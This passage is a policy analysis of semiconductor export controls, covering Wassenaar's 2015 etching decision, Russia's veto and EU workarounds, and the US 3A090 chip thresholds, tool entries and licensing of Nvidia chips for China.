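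The members sometimes kept a control on a tool despite its civilian uses. At the same 2011 meeting, they considered reactors for metal-organic chemical vapour deposition, which make compound semiconductors. Manufacturers had begun to use these reactors for LEDs and mobile phone parts as well as military radar. The members removed the reactors from Wassenaar's Sensitive List, a shorter list of items that get closer attention, but kept them in 3B001.

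### The etching paragraph and the 2015 finding

Paragraph 3B001.c covered anisotropic plasma etching tools, which cut straight down into the wafer without widening the trench. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), a tool needed a licence if it was designed or optimised for features of 65 nm or less and its results varied by no more than 10% across the wafer, excluding the outer 2 mm.

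The notice responded to a claim that SEMI, the international trade association of chip equipment makers, made to the Bureau in July 2014. SEMI said that Chinese firms already made enough comparable tools to render the American control ineffective. US law at the time let the Commerce Department examine such claims, known as foreign availability claims. The claimant had to show that a non-American source could supply China with enough of the item, at comparable quality, to make the control ineffective.

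The Bureau allowed 15 days for public comments, consulted other agencies and sent staff to China. There they visited a company that made etching tools meeting the 3B001.c thresholds and a chip factory that used a Chinese tool. On 9 February, the department announced in the Federal Register (2015) that it had found the claim correct and that the Bureau had already sent the State Department a proposal to delete the Wassenaar paragraph.

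The announcement does not name the Chinese company, but it was probably AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* reports that SEMI credited AMEC with helping to validate the claim. AMEC thus helped its American competitors sell more freely in China. SEMI presented the decision as ending a disadvantage for American firms, which had needed licences when some foreign competitors did not.

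The announcement contains neither the Chinese production figures nor the test results that the Bureau had asked the public for, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. A visit to one toolmaker and one customer can establish that a comparable tool exists, but it is weaker evidence that China could obtain enough of these tools to equip its factories.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed American firms to ship advanced etching tools to civilian customers in China under a general exception, without individual licences. Wassenaar's members agreed that December to delete the paragraph controlling the tools, and the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed it from the US list the following September. Because the list controls much chipmaking software and know-how by reference to the equipment it covers, the deletion also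 lifted controls on the designs for these tools, which could be worth more to a competitor than a single machine.

### Would foreign availability justify the deletion today?

The case against controlling etching tools at the old 65 nm threshold is stronger now than it was in 2015. Chinese toolmakers have improved, and AMEC reports that chipmakers use its etching tools on production lines for 5 nm chips. If Wassenaar restored the 65 nm paragraph, exporters would need licences for tools that Chinese factories can buy at home.

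But the finding did not justify removing all etching tools from the list. It showed that a Chinese firm could match foreign tools at 65 nm, when the most advanced chipmakers were already producing at 14 nm. Members could have narrowed the control to more advanced tools, as they had done for lithography a year earlier and regularly do for computers. Instead, they deleted the paragraph, which also decontrolled the best etching tools, for which nobody had shown a Chinese equivalent.

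The case of Fujian Jinhua also casts some doubt on the Commerce Department's 2015 conclusion that China could get enough etching tools of its own. The loss of American suppliers stopped Jinhua's plant. Jinhua lost deposition and process control tools as well, so the case does not prove that Chinese etching tools were inadequate. It does suggest that the availability of one tool is weak evidence that a factory can operate, since a control on any other indispensable step can stop production.

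Another problem is that a government can create foreign availability on purpose. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes more than a decade of Chinese subsidies for toolmakers, and a 2006 state plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. If controls lapse whenever a subsidised firm produces something comparable, the subsidy also gives the country access to the foreign originals. Keeping the controls, however, protects the subsidised firm from foreign competition at home.

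In 2015 the existence of a Chinese toolmaker was grounds for lifting a control. By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued instead that growth in China's toolmaking industry would undermine the other controls, and it restricted exports of listed parts for building chipmaking tools. One commenter objected that basic chipmaking tools and the items needed to build them were already widely available in China. The Bureau did not dispute this, but answered that it gave priority to coordinating controls with other governments.

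The Bureau did accept some narrower objections. It dropped a 2022 control on tools that deposit thin layers of cobalt after a commenter pointed out that the control also covered equipment factories had used for 65 nm chips for over a decade. Another commenter noted that factories had used tungsten deposition tools at 90 nm and above for more than twenty years, and the Bureau rewrote its control on those tools to specify the advanced processes it was meant to cover. Narrowing a control this way is a better use of the availability test than the 2015 deletion, because it releases the older tools and keeps the newer ones under control.

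Wassenaar members would need to write a new paragraph on etching with the same precision. They would have to specify capabilities that Chinese firms do not yet offer in quantity, and update the paragraph as those firms catch up.

The test would currently support controlling immersion lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute attributes 90% of shipments of these machines to ASML, and SMIC has only been testing a Chinese-made one designed for 28 nm chips, which does not amount to sufficient quantity or comparable quality. If Chinese firms begin to produce these machines in volume, the argument for removing etching tools from the list in 2015 would apply to them too.

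## Why have Wassenaar members not added the missing items, and could a smaller group?

Any of Wassenaar's 42 members can block an addition to the list, and Russia has reportedly blocked several since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. These vetoes help explain why items are still missing, but members had already created much of the gap by agreement before then. Some members also hesitate over controls that seem aimed at China. A smaller group can adopt the missing entries without Russia, as the EU and Britain began doing together in 2025, but it leaves out countries through which buyers can obtain chips and tools second-hand.

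### How an item gets onto the list

A new entry begins as a proposal from a member government. Technical specialists from the member states negotiate its wording and thresholds in the Experts Group, while a General Working Group handles wider policy. Both groups prepare recommendations for the plenary, where all members make the final decision, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. If one state objects, the sponsors have to rewrite the proposal or bring it back the following year, so a single entry can take up to three years.

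Members have also agreed that a proposed item should be a major or key element in developing, producing or using military capabilities. They then consider whether countries outside the group can supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether experts can specify it clearly and objectively. An AI training chip is fairly easy to specify because its processing speed can be defined. It is harder to show that the chip is a major or key element in military capabilities, since companies buy it mainly for civilian work.

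When all Wassenaar members want a change to the list, they can make it within months, without waiting for their annual plenary meeting. In 2005, the two working groups agreed on a set of changes on 5 April, and members approved them in writing by 3 June, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2005). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that the pandemic prevented plenary meetings between 2019 and late 2022. Members still updated the list in December 2021.

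Chairing a Wassenaar body does not help much either, because a chair can steer the agenda and look for compromises but cannot overrule an objection. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has led the Experts Group since January 2025, and South Korea, a major chip producer, took over as chair of the plenary in 2026.

### The evidence for a Russian veto

Members negotiate in confidence, and the chair's annual statement covers what they agreed. The 2024 and 2025 statements mention no failed proposals, so outsiders depend on what officials and experts have chosen to disclose.

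The best-known official account, the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (January 2024), says only that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies. It cites 2023 testimony to the US Senate by Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department. The Commission relied on this indirect source even though 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members are EU states, whose officials took part in the discussions. The Commission itself has no seat, and confidentiality may have prevented it from citing those officials.

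In the text accompanying its new control list in September 2025, the European Commission (2025) attributed the difficulty of reaching agreement to Russia's behaviour since the invasion, without the earlier hedge. The Commission consults experts from every member state before adopting such a list, so officials with first-hand knowledge had a chance to correct the claim. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025, also states that a Russian veto prevented consensus on several additions. *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), by the law firm Pillsbury, says the vetoes began in 2022.

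Russia also has a plausible motive to block new entries. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes Russia as valuing its membership for the international status and for the power to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. Western governments already restrict sales of advanced electronics to Russia, but a Wassenaar entry would also oblige members such as Turkey and India, both of which have been routes for sanctioned goods, to license exports of the same items.

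Together, these accounts are good evidence that Russia has used its veto, but they do not establish which items it blocked or whether it always acted alone. The White Paper attributes the blockage to "certain members, in particular Russia", so other members may also have blocked items. None of the accounts identifies a vetoed proposal on AI training chips. Some of the EU's new chip and tool entries probably began as Wassenaar proposals, but it is not public how far each one got before it failed.

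Officials are similarly discreet about who blocks new members, whose admission also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* blames Russia for Montenegro's exclusion. But the outlet also quotes a European Commission report that attributes Albania's exclusion only to "one of the participating countries". Albania's embassy did not answer when Radio Free Europe asked whether that country was Russia.

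### What members agreed on anyway

The gap existed before 2022, so a Russian veto since then cannot explain it. Members removed chipmaking tools from the list between 2011 and 2015, and each decision needed the consent of every member, including the United States.

In their last update before Russia invaded Ukraine, Wassenaar members could evidently still agree, with Russia's consent, on controls for advanced chip technology. In December 2021 they added an entry for software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021). In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides, and chipmakers have adopted them for their most advanced processors. Members also extended the entries on semiconductor materials to gallium oxide and diamond, which can withstand high voltages.

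The same update raised the limit for computers to 70 weighted teraflops, which freed servers with eight A100s from the control more than a year after Nvidia began selling the chip. Members chose to relax the relevant entry. They may have been thinking only of ordinary servers, but nothing in the public record suggests that Russia was then blocking a control on AI chips.

Members still added some items after the invasion. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing the metal alloy powders that high-performance 3D printers use. Members also clarified an entry on wafers with epitaxial layers. Russia must have consented to all of these changes. Pillsbury's description of progress as "effectively stalled" is therefore too strong, even for dual-use items.

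A year earlier, SIPRI had found that in 2023 the regimes that include Russia struggled to agree on statements, chairs and new categories of controlled items, but continued to make incremental updates and hold technical discussions. The 2025 results fit that pattern, as they included no new controls of the kind adopted in 2024. A general control on AI training chips would be a new kind of entry with a new measure of performance, so it would be the type of change that SIPRI found these regimes struggled to agree on.

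### The disagreement about China

Wassenaar's founding document states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* interprets this as an explicit ban on controls that target a single country. The ban would not rule out an entry for AI chips, because a list entry applies to every destination outside the exporting country's own exemptions. But it does make the American case awkward to present, because the United States has justified its chip controls mainly by the need to slow China, and a Wassenaar proposal has to be based on the item's military importance regardless of destination.

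Members would also have remained free to grant licences after agreeing to an entry, because Wassenaar leaves each decision to the exporting government. A Dutch or Japanese licensing office could have approved every shipment to China and still complied with the list. CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, let its members veto certain sales by one another.

CSIS reports concern among European governments that controls aimed openly at China would provoke its leadership and damage trade and investment. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, responded to Dutch alignment with the United States by warning that "China won't just swallow this". In the White Paper, the Commission described pressure from both sides. Allies ask a state with a key technology to copy controls based on the allies' own security assessments, while the countries targeted by those controls threaten retaliation.

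Russia's veto has probably been the immediate obstacle to several entries, but the other 41 members would not have agreed quickly on chips if Russia had left in 2022. The EU's member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, and the resulting EU list includes AI training chips. That was more than two and a half years after the first American rule, and it followed heavy pressure from Washington. It is unknown how India, Turkey or South Africa would have decided.

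### Could members expel Russia?

Expelling Russia would remove one veto while keeping the existing list, secretariat and other members. US and EU officials discussed excluding Russia at their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024 but reached no conclusion.

Removing Russia would be difficult because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. CSIS points out that members would have to agree unanimously, and Russia would not vote for its own removal or leave voluntarily. An attempt to expel it might also alienate other members and cause several to leave. CSIS found few precedents in other organisations; one is the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

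Expelling Russia would still leave 41 governments with a veto each. A member that wanted to protect its trade with China could no longer rely on Russia to block a proposal, but it could still use its own veto.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

The more practical idea is to leave Russia in Wassenaar and adopt the blocked texts anyway. This is what "Wassenaar minus one" most often means, though people also use the phrase for other plans, including expulsion. Each government puts the entries that experts have already negotiated into its own law. This approach uses the existing technical work, lets the numbers match across countries, and requires no new treaty or institution.

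Individual states acted first, and CSIS counts France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway among those that changed their own controls on advanced technologies in 2024. By that autumn the United States had recognised eleven countries' controls as equivalent for at least some items and offered a licence exception for exports to them. Japan presented its additions as a supplement to Wassenaar. Norway stressed that such controls work only if as many countries as possible introduce the same ones.

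The weakness of acting country by country is clearest inside the EU, where goods cross internal borders without an export licence. The White Paper gives the example of a Spanish exporter who is barred by a Spanish control from shipping a product directly to a country outside the EU. The exporter can sell it to a customer in a member state without that control, and that customer can legally export it. The Spanish company loses business, and the product still leaves the EU. Some governments could not create their own control lists because their national law gave them no basis for doing so.

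The European Commission therefore proposed to put the blocked items on the EU's common list, but it needed a legal way to do so. Apart from a narrow power over cyber-surveillance tools, the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes. The White Paper set out two routes:

- **Ordinary legislation.** The European Parliament and the Council would jointly adopt the new entries. This route required no international commitment, but both institutions could amend the text and it could take a long time.
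- **A delegated act.** The Commission would update the list itself, as it does for the regimes' decisions. The law allowed this only if the update reflected international commitments by the member states.

In May 2024, EU ministers supported adopting controls whose formal approval Russia was blocking. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed their support and called for "one set of uniform EU controls", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The ministers asked for "further analysis" of a law for adding items temporarily. The Commission did not need that law in the end, because the commitments that member states reported in May 2025 met the condition for a delegated act. It adopted the new list that September.

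This solution depends on a generous reading of "international commitments". The law was written with the regimes' decisions in mind, and Wassenaar had not adopted these items. The Commission answers that member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". In July 2026 the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) described such commitments, alongside regime decisions, as a normal basis for updating the list. In it, the Commission also sought to extend its power to make these updates for another five years. The EU used the same method again in its November 2026 update. Britain's matching regulations were due to come into force on 1 December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

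### What industry and Japan wanted

European companies broadly supported common EU action, mainly because they disliked having to follow different national lists. CSIS collected most of the positions below, which date from the 2024 debate. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, published its own position.

| Organisation | Members | Position |
|---|---|---|
| VDMA | More than 3,600 German and European engineering companies | Wassenaar members should implement the controls they have discussed, whatever Russia vetoes |
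| Confederation of Finnish Industries | Finnish employers | The blockage has led to unilateral controls that differ within the EU |
| Technology Industries of Sweden and the Swedish Security and Defence Industry Association | Swedish manufacturers | The EU should set up its own regime, separate from Wassenaar |
| Digital Europe | European technology companies | Expert groups should discuss each critical technology, and the EU should coordinate with the United States |
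| American Chamber of Commerce to the EU | American companies in Europe | Conflicting national rules are hard for smaller companies to follow |
| Bitkom | German digital companies | A coordinated European approach should remove the problems that national listings cause |

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry took a different approach to the same problem in an interim report of April 2024, which described the export control framework as "at a turning point". According to CSIS, the report proposed stronger catch-all controls for conventional weapons, clearer warning signs for risky deals, and a narrower range of regulated items. The ministry also wanted closer cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are outside Wassenaar. This approach depends less on agreeing new entries, but catch-all controls work only if someone knows about the buyer before the goods leave.

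By 2025 the European argument had shifted towards economic security. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the Commission's step "vital for the economic security of European companies", according to Holland High Tech. Holland High Tech also reports warnings that the EU should be careful with China, which restricts exports of critical minerals. A common list offers some protection, because China would find it harder to single out the Netherlands for a decision that all 27 member states had made.

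### A new regime for chip and tool suppliers

A more ambitious plan is a separate organisation for the states that make the chips and the equipment. Its members could choose its purpose, including slowing China's military use of AI, a goal that Wassenaar's founding text makes difficult to adopt. Besides keeping a common list, they could consult each other before granting licences, so that a toolmaker in one country would be less likely to win an order that another country had just refused to license.

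CSIS suggests small regimes modelled on the G7, with members including South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. It argues that smaller coalitions share information better and decide faster, and that existing groups such as AUKUS (Australia, Britain and the United States) are too narrow. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, July 2026) urges the United States to rally its partners to deny China the tools critical to its military ambitions. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would increase pressure on these partners.

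A strong argument for a new or informal group is that it could include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot join Wassenaar. In a looser arrangement, governments could recognise each other's matching controls without settling Taiwan's legal status.

The arguments against a formal regime are mostly political. CSIS reports that experts consider a new international institution impractical for most governments. Replacing Wassenaar with one could also undermine the laws of countries that rely on its list. European governments would be joining a group that China would certainly see as directed against it, and they would want assurance that the controls did not mainly benefit American companies. SIPRI found no significant efforts in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments and took this as a sign that many states still value them.

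A supplier regime would also need its own rule for making decisions. If it kept consensus, Russia could no longer block controls, but the governments with the most to lose commercially could. The Netherlands could block a control on ASML's machines, and Japan could block one on its own toolmakers. Majority voting would avoid that, but neither government seems likely to let others decide what its most valuable companies may sell. A smaller group would have fewer and more similar interests to reconcile, which is a real but limited advantage.

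### What a smaller group gains and loses

Supporters of a smaller group mention speed more often than any other benefit. The EU's chip entry came into force about three years after the American one, which is no faster than CSIS expects a Wassenaar addition to be. But much of that time went into finding a legal route and persuading governments. Once the route was established, the EU produced its next additions in a year.

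Common parameters are a second, still incomplete gain. Pillsbury notes that EU, British and American controls are converging but differ in scope, and advises exporters to check products against all three. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 exceeds the American threshold but not the general threshold in the EU's 2025 list. By contrast, Wassenaar members agree on a single text, even if they adopt it at different times.

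The main drawback of a smaller group is that its list would reach fewer countries. India and Turkey are Wassenaar members, so adding an item to Wassenaar's list would commit them to licensing its export and give other governments grounds to complain if they did not. A group of chip and tool suppliers would probably include neither. Some non-members, such as Taiwan, also follow Wassenaar's list, and members encourage this by briefing outside governments on changes. A list adopted by only some suppliers does not spread this way, so its sponsors have to persuade each government separately. It may still be copied through the EU's Annex I, which combines the lists of all the regimes and serves as a model for other countries.

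CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Many of the grey-zone countries already see Wassenaar and the other export control regimes as clubs of rich suppliers. Three United Nations resolutions, the latest from 2024, expressed concern about "undue" restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes, and SIPRI reports that many states regarded them as criticism of the regimes. If a smaller group openly targeted China, that criticism would be more credible and the grey-zone countries would be less likely to cooperate.

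These losses matter more for chips than for tools. An immersion lithography machine comes from one of two companies, fills a room, and needs spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. If the Netherlands and Japan control it, whether Turkey does too makes little difference. AI chips fit in a suitcase and work in any suitable server, so a buyer in a country without controls can resell them. A few supplier governments can therefore close most of the gap for the most important tools on their own, but controls on chips also depend on the countries where the chips are first sold.

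## How did the United States list the chips and tools itself?

The United States put AI training chips on its own list in October 2022, under entry 3A090. The entry first identified these chips by both their speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Since November 2023 it has used speed, and speed per unit of chip area. Other entries cover servers, high-bandwidth memory and many advanced chipmaking tools, and US rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan and some tools made elsewhere. The entries require a licence but do not forbid a sale. Since January 2026 the government has decided case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200.

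### The October 2022 entry and the chips built to avoid it

In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips in China. Two months later it created a list entry, 3A090, that applied to every company. It described 3A090 as a unilateral control, which it would replace if a multilateral regime adopted one. The first 0 in the number is therefore misleading for anyone used to the EU list, where a 0 in that position marks an item that Wassenaar has adopted.

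Under the first version, a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions, a figure that Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* also gives. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, also had to be at least 4,800. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) notes that these figures matched Nvidia's A100 almost exactly, though it wrongly presents the two conditions as alternatives.

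That made the rule easy for Nvidia to avoid. It reduced the A100's transfer rate from 600 to 400 GB/s, left its AI computing speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, reducing its transfer rate from 900 to 400 GB/s to make the H800 for China.

The transfer rate matters because a large AI model does not fit on one chip. Developers spread training over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links make the chips wait. The Bureau probably hoped to restrict large clusters without restricting chips used on their own. But programmers can reduce the wait by sending less data, or sending it while the chips are still calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

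According to Gupta and Reddie, another weakness is that the American company Cerebras could export its WSE-2 processor without a licence. The WSE-2 takes up a whole wafer, so most of the traffic that would otherwise pass between chips stays on one piece of silicon. Its external transfer rate is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer rate and rewrote the entry to use two measures, Total Processing Performance (TPP) and performance density. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau disagreed, but said it was simplifying the calculation.

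The formula for TPP is the one that the EU later adopted, 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. For the server version of the H100, Nvidia's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, including the doubling for matrices with many zeros. The US entry counts only dense matrices, for which the chip reaches 1,979 trillion. MacTOPS is half of that, so

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The result at 16 bits is the same. At 64 bits it would be only 4,288, but the highest result counts.

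Gupta and Reddie had instead recommended that the government look at particular AI workloads, use the MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast machines run standard models, and revise the thresholds every two years. Benchmark scores would probably track a chip's usefulness better than TPP does. But they also depend on software, which can improve after the sale, while an exporter can calculate TPP from a datasheet before the chip ships.

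### Performance density and the current thresholds

A threshold for speed alone would have left another way out. A designer could divide a powerful processor into smaller chips, each below the threshold, and let the customer connect them again. An American official told Export Compliance Daily that the density measure was meant to stop such "chiplet workarounds". The formula is

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

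where the area is in square millimetres. It includes only silicon made with "non-planar" transistors, the raised kind that chipmakers use at about 16 nm and below. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of 15,832 / 814 = 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each would have a TPP of only 3,958, but the density would still be 19.4. The entry covers such a chip under paragraph a.2:

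| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

For most data-centre chips, the effective threshold is lower than the often-quoted TPP of 4,800. A standard lithography machine can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon. A chip of that size with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 threshold in paragraph b.1. A modern data-centre chip on one piece of silicon is therefore listed once its TPP reaches 2,400. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 falls outside paragraph b.2 only if its area exceeds 750 mm².

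Nvidia's H20, designed for China after the 2023 rule, fits that opening closely. It has a TPP of 2,368 and the same large chip area as the H100. The table compares it with other Nvidia chips, using figures from datasheets and published chip sizes.

| Chip | Transfer rate (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Meets the 2022 test? | Meets the current test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes (a) |
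| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes (a) |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes (a) |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes (a) |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| B300 | 1,800 | 54,000 | About 33 | Yes | Yes (a) |

The B300, which scores almost nothing on Wassenaar's 64-bit measure, comes out far ahead here because TPP counts its 4-bit arithmetic.

The entry treats gaming chips more leniently. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card slightly exceeded that limit, at about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

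In 2023 the Bureau created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets exporters ship chips in paragraph b, and gaming chips above 4,800, to China without a licence if they notify the Bureau beforehand and it does not object. Data-centre chips in paragraph a do not qualify.

### Servers and memory

Along with 3A090, the Bureau added entry 4A090, which covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain listed chips. But some servers already belonged in older entries. A server with eight H100s meets 4A003, the Wassenaar-based entry for fast computers, and others belong under encryption equipment. So in 2023 the Bureau added a paragraph z to nine existing entries. A server that contains listed AI chips now needs the same licence whether the exporter classifies it under 4A090, 4A003.z or the encryption entry 5A002.z.

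The Bureau of Industry and Security then added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. AI chips depend on it because they can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. A Chinese company with its own processor design would still need HBM, and the leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

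The new paragraph, 3A090.c, has its own density measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s / area of the stack in mm²

The threshold is 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers 819 GB/s from about 110 mm², or roughly 7 GB/s per square millimetre. In 2024 the threshold covered every kind of HBM in production. The control paragraph does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because the processor then determines whether the product needs a licence.

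### The tool entries

For chipmaking equipment, the Bureau first created a separate entry, 3B090, which Hogan Lovells' *BIS Imposes Significant New Export Controls on China Regarding Semiconductors and Supercomputers* describes. In 2023 the Bureau moved the contents of 3B090 into 3B001, an entry the United States shares with Wassenaar, and added more items. The American 3B001 is now much longer than the Wassenaar version.

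| Paragraphs of the US 3B001 | What the United States added |
|---|---|
| a.4 | Reactors for growing silicon and silicon-germanium crystal layers |
| c | Advanced etching tools |
| d | Deposition tools for metal contacts, transistor gates and insulating films |
| f | Immersion DUV lithography machines |
| k to n | Equipment for making EUV masks and their protective films, and for processing EUV photoresist |
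| o, p | Some annealing and cleaning tools |

The entry defines etching and deposition tools mainly by which steps of advanced chipmaking they can perform. For example, paragraph c covers tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Factories need this selectivity to make gate-all-around transistors, because they build the channels from alternating layers of the two materials and then etch one away. Ordinary etching tools for 65 nm chips, which led Wassenaar to drop its control in 2015, do not meet this threshold.

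For lithography, the Bureau kept Wassenaar's 45 nm limit but lowered K from 0.35 to 0.25, which brings the calculated resolution of the best immersion machines below the limit. In October 2023 it also set two brackets for overlay, which multiple patterning depends on. One covers machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, and the other covers those above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm, including ASML's older 1970i and 1980i models.

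The Bureau introduced these controls with little warning. When commenters asked for longer notice, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to 24 more types of tool, adding some to 3B001 and others to two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994. The additions include more equipment for implanting, etching, deposition and lithography, as well as inspection and metrology tools, which Wassenaar has never covered. The new entries matter most for sales to certain Chinese factories on the Bureau's Entity List, because a special rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made tools sold to those buyers.

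### Chips from Taiwan and tools from allied states

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the country or originate there. Such a control would have missed most AI training chips, since Nvidia designs them in California but has TSMC make them in Taiwan. It would also have let Chinese companies order chips of their own design from TSMC. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by claiming jurisdiction over certain goods based on the technology used to design or make them.

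Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. No American company is a party to the sale, and the chip never enters the United States. TSMC still needs a US licence to ship it to China if the chip meets 3A090 and if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is the product of specified American technology or software. The second condition is practically always met, because every advanced chip factory outside China uses American equipment, such as etching tools from Lam Research or inspection tools from KLA.

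The 2022 rule also covers chip designs. If a Chinese company developed a design with certain American software, it needs a US licence to send the production data out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised foreign factories to check that the company has this licence, since they may not use the data without it. US officials can hardly inspect design offices in China, but a factory that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of its American suppliers.

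A contract manufacturer cannot easily check a chip's TPP, because that figure appears on a datasheet and the manufacturer receives only a layout. A dishonest customer can therefore describe an AI chip as something else. In 2023 the Bureau offered a rule of thumb that a Chinese order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors is a warning sign; an H100 has 80 billion. This was not enough, as TSMC was later found to have made silicon for another Chinese company that ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

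The Bureau of Industry and Security then reversed the burden of proof. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), chipmakers have had to presume since 31 January 2025 that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. They can overcome the presumption if the designer or the packaging company has the Bureau's approval, or if the chip has few enough transistors and a trustworthy company packages it. In November 2026 the Bureau reduced these options for designers from certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

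US jurisdiction over foreign tools has more exceptions. A Dutch or Japanese machine usually contains some American parts, but under the normal rule those parts bring the machine under US control only if they exceed 25% of its value. In 2023 the Bureau lowered that share to zero for certain immersion lithography machines, unless the exporting country had its own control. The December 2024 rule extended US control to foreign tools that contain even one chip made with American technology, as almost any modern machine does. One version of this rule applies to the most advanced tools going to any buyer in China, and another applies to a longer list of tools, including 3B993 and 3B994, going to named factories.

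However, the December 2024 provisions exempt tools shipped from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The United States left control of those tools to governments that were adding similar entries to their own lists. The exemption does not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Controls on the most important foreign toolmakers therefore depend mainly on Dutch and Japanese law.

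Since October 2022, the United States has also required its citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when the equipment is otherwise outside US rules. Support includes arranging deliveries and repairing machines. The requirement applies even if an American engineer does not know what a factory's chips are for. The Bureau explained that China's merging of civilian and military industry made this hard to know.

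### What a licence requirement has meant for China

In 2022 the Bureau announced a presumption of denial for China: it would refuse licence applications unless the exporter gave strong reasons for approval. As an exception, it would consider case by case any applications to send chipmaking items to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or close partners. In 2023 it kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and adopted a presumption of approval for most other destinations where a licence was required.

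The H20 shows that licensing decisions can change faster than the list. The chip fell outside 3A090, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until April 2025. Its low TPP understated its value, since its memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's. That makes it good at running finished AI models, which often requires more data movement than calculation. In April 2025 the Bureau told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, as it had done with the A100 in 2022. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from these sales.

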